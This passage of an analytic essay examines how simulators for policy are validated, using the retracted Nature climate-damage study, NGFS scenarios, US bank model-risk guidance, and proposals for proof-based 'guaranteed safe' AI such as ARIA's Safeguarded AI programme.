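The data showed Uzbekistan's output falling by almost 90% in 2000 and rising by more than 90% in some regions in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's yearly growth over the past 40 years has ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%. PIK traced the drop in 2000 to the figures for 1995–1999, which used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source.

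One small country could have so much influence because the statistical method minimises squared errors. A swing of 90% is 30 times as large as a swing of 3%, but its square is 900 times as large.

Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, used Kotz and colleagues' public data and code and found a separate problem. Kotz and colleagues had data for about 20 regions per country and treated the regions as largely independent evidence. But regions of one country tend to boom and slump together, and the part of their growth that the model did not explain had an average correlation of 0.65. For a simple average, the formula for panels of judges implies that 20 regions with this correlation provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

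Kotz and colleagues found that the losses under high and low emissions would become statistically distinguishable in 2049. After Schötz allowed for the correlation, that date moved beyond 2100. The data therefore support a much less precise estimate of climate damage than the original paper suggested, but they do not show that the damage is small.

### The response to the errors

Kotz and colleagues broadly accepted the criticisms and published a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. The revised projection was a 17% loss by mid-century, with a likely range of 6–31%.

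Hsiang objected that Kotz and colleagues had changed the method as well as the data in their revision, and so kept roughly the same answer. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant regions of the same economy. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations weakened with distance, but Schötz's figures suggest that national borders matter more than distance. The average correlation between regions of the same country was 0.65 if they were less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 if they were further apart. Between nearby regions in different countries, it was 0.17.

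*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 with the agreement of Kotz and colleagues. They "acknowledge that these changes are too substantial for a correction", according to the journal's notice, quoted by Retraction Watch. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility for the original oversight and announced they would submit a new version for peer review.

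Before the retraction, NGFS had told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to consider it when interpreting the scenarios, but did not withdraw the affected figures. It said the retraction did not affect its short-term scenarios or most results about the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy. It also promised an updated method for the long-term scenarios due at the end of 2026, with advice from a new independent scientific committee. In a notice listing the affected variables, NGFS (2025) reminded banks that they remain responsible for their own risk management.

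*A huge retraction the usual playbook and reason for optimism*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that users should ignore the affected results. NGFS defends its scenarios as illustrations of plausible futures, not forecasts. That defence is reasonable if a bank only wants to know whether it would survive a severe loss, but it doesn't work for scoring, where the size of the damage can decide which policy wins. Suppose a policy costs 4% of output and prevents a third of the damage. It is worthwhile if the damage is 19% of output, because it saves about 6%, but not if the damage is 6%, because it then saves only 2%.

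### What peer review and adoption missed

Peer reviewers rightly suspected a problem but did not find its cause. *Nature* corrected the paper in July 2024, but only because some rows of data contained decimals instead of percentages. NGFS listed several limitations of the damage function, including that it left out sea-level rise, tipping points and future adaptation, but a list of omissions can't warn users about false data in the model. The estimate's adoption greatly increased its influence but did not expose the error.

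A check of the code would probably have missed the error too, because a correct program still gives a wrong answer when the data are wrong. The test that found it required public data and someone willing to repeat the analysis leaving out each country in turn, but no new theory of climate or growth. The critique appeared almost 16 months after the paper, when the estimate had already been in the NGFS scenarios for nine months.

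Correct data would still leave the size of the damage very uncertain. The investor Garvin Jabusch describes a study in which Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess repeated several major analyses of climate and growth. A handful of historical shocks, such as the Rwandan genocide and the collapse of the Soviet Union, accounted for 20–50% of the statistical findings. Curtin and Burgess concluded that historical data cannot give a reliable figure for the damage, which does not mean that the damage is small.

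### Who could do the checking

Several groups could validate a simulator, and each has different strengths:

| Validator | Interests | Access | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Want people to accept the simulator | Complete | Know the design best, but may overlook their own assumptions |
| Independent modellers | Gain credit for finding errors, but may prefer a rival model | Whatever the developers share | Strong on methods, weaker on local facts |
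| Regulators | Have to answer for failures, but may already depend on the simulator | Can often demand it | Varies, and may depend on outside experts |
| Affected people | Bear the consequences, but may want a particular result | Usually very little | Know their own circumstances, but few can check the code |

Developers have to do much of the validation, because nobody else knows the simulator as well, but they may set out to show that it works. Oreskes and colleagues cite one group of scientists who defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating regulatory compliance, a definition that assumes the model will pass.

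A validator's independence depends on more than their employer. Schötz worked at PIK, the same institute as Kotz and colleagues, and still published a critique that undermined their main result. Hsiang worked elsewhere but had co-written an earlier estimate of how temperature affects economic growth, so he might have had an interest in the outcome. That interest mattered less because the data and code were public, and anyone could remove Uzbekistan and check how the result changed.

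Affected people can contribute more than the table might suggest. A shopkeeper in Uzbekistan in 2000 could have told the researchers that the economy had not shrunk by 90% that year. To use such knowledge, developers have to show people the simulator's results about their own lives in a form they can recognise. A chart of simulated economic output in each region would work better than the equations.

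Regulators are the only group in the table that can often demand access to a simulator and stop others from using it. But a regulator that has built a simulator into its own rules has a reason to treat the simulator's errors as minor. It would be better for one body to choose the simulator and another to decide whether it has failed.

### A working rule from US banking

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011, US regulators published guidance on checking these models, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2.

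The new guidance includes a principle called effective challenge. The people who question a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence in the organisation to get it changed. They should normally review the model before anyone uses it. They examine its design and assumptions, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

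The guidance also covers models and data that a bank obtains from others, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. By this standard, a bank that used the NGFS damage function should have tested it, or had someone else test it, instead of relying on the network's reputation. The guidance warns about models that share data or assumptions. When many banks use one set of scenarios, a single error can distort all their estimates in the same direction.

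The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model that predicts the consequences of a decision. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators, announced that they would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

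The principle of effective challenge would suit simulators of public policy, but a bank can compare a model's output with outcomes much more easily than a government can. The bank makes thousands of loans and learns within a few years which borrowers failed to repay, while a government waits decades for the results of a climate policy and has only one set of results to compare.

### If people cannot judge the decision, can they judge the simulator?

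Developers turn to simulators because human judges can't foresee the effects of some decisions. But judging a simulator of those effects also seems to require foreseeing them. Using a second simulator to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the second.

The best reply is that checking a prediction is easier than making one. Few people can predict how a tax schedule will affect output in three years, but almost anyone can later compare a forecast with the published figure. A simulator also predicts many things besides the final score, such as changes in prices and working hours, and people can test these predictions separately. If they prove accurate, people have some reason to trust the simulator about decisions they can't judge themselves.

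Checking a simulator against observed outcomes works much better for frequent events than for rare ones. Suppose two simulators differ only in the yearly chance of a banking crisis, which is 1% in the first and 3% in the second. The probability of thirty years without a crisis is then 74% in the first and 40% in the second, so observing such a period favours the first by less than two to one. Yet expected losses from crises are three times as high in the second, which could easily change the choice of banking rules.

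Slow effects raise a similar problem. Nobody can check a fifty-year prediction before making the decision, and the developers will probably have replaced the simulator long before anyone knows the result. They could start the simulator from conditions in 1975 and see whether it predicts the present, but they already know what happened, and a language model will have learned about it in training, so a correct result would be weaker evidence that the simulator can predict the future.

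A simulator's success on predictions that people can test supports its untestable predictions only if both depend on the same causes. Accurate forecasts of household spending, for example, are weak evidence that it can predict whether a new banking rule would cause a bank run. People still have to judge which tests are relevant, but they are judging a simulator's assumptions and test results, which many people can examine for years before a decision depends on them. This is an advantage over asking one evaluator to guess the effects of each decision, though the advantage is smallest for rare and slow effects, for which people most need a simulator.

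### Proofs that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and his co-authors, proposes making these assumptions explicit and proving what follows from them. It adds a verifier to the world model and the specification. This program tries to prove that an AI system will meet the specification, or to calculate an upper limit on the chance that it won't. The paper compares this approach with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

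The proof is only about what happens in the world model. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a decision rule is safe for *n* steps, then

$$P(\text{safe in the world}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 1% and each step is a year, the guarantee for fifty years is only about 60%. The value of ε has to come from testing the world model, not from the proof, and for an economy those tests may be too weak to show that ε is small.

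In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a popular software-testing tool, objects that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time analysing specific threats. Andrew Dickson makes a related point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he writes that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only whether its software would run as designed, not the landing itself.

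The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be accurate without being precise, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests treating human behaviour similarly, by listing everything people might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. The post also recommends monitoring the system during use and switching to a more cautious one if events depart from the model, so that the proof needs to cover only a short period.

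These measures could work well for a robot or a power station, which can switch to a safe mode. They are less suitable for societies, because an economy has no safe mode and a tax can cause harm long after a short guarantee has expired. As with worst-case optimisation, a model that allows for everything people might do may also include cases in which every policy ends badly, and the verifier could then approve none of them.

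Dalrymple and his co-authors also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI system might have an accurate model that nobody can read, or one accurate only about the things its plan depends on. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit world model at least lets other people examine them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research direction but describes them as still challenging to build.

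### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has supported work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme's original aims were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

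ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for that work into tools for building mathematical models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director in spring 2026 (ARIA, 2026).

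In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which sets out the programme's current plan, Ammann accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications will initially focus on cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start because software is much closer to a closed system than an economy is. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

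For possible later applications such as climate and macroeconomic models, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to check for consistency instead of correctness. Such a check might have revealed, for example, that Uzbekistan's output fell by 90% in one data source and grew steadily in another. But the town could not use consistency to decide whether to raise its parking fee or buy more buses, because both of its simulators are consistent with themselves and with every year on record.
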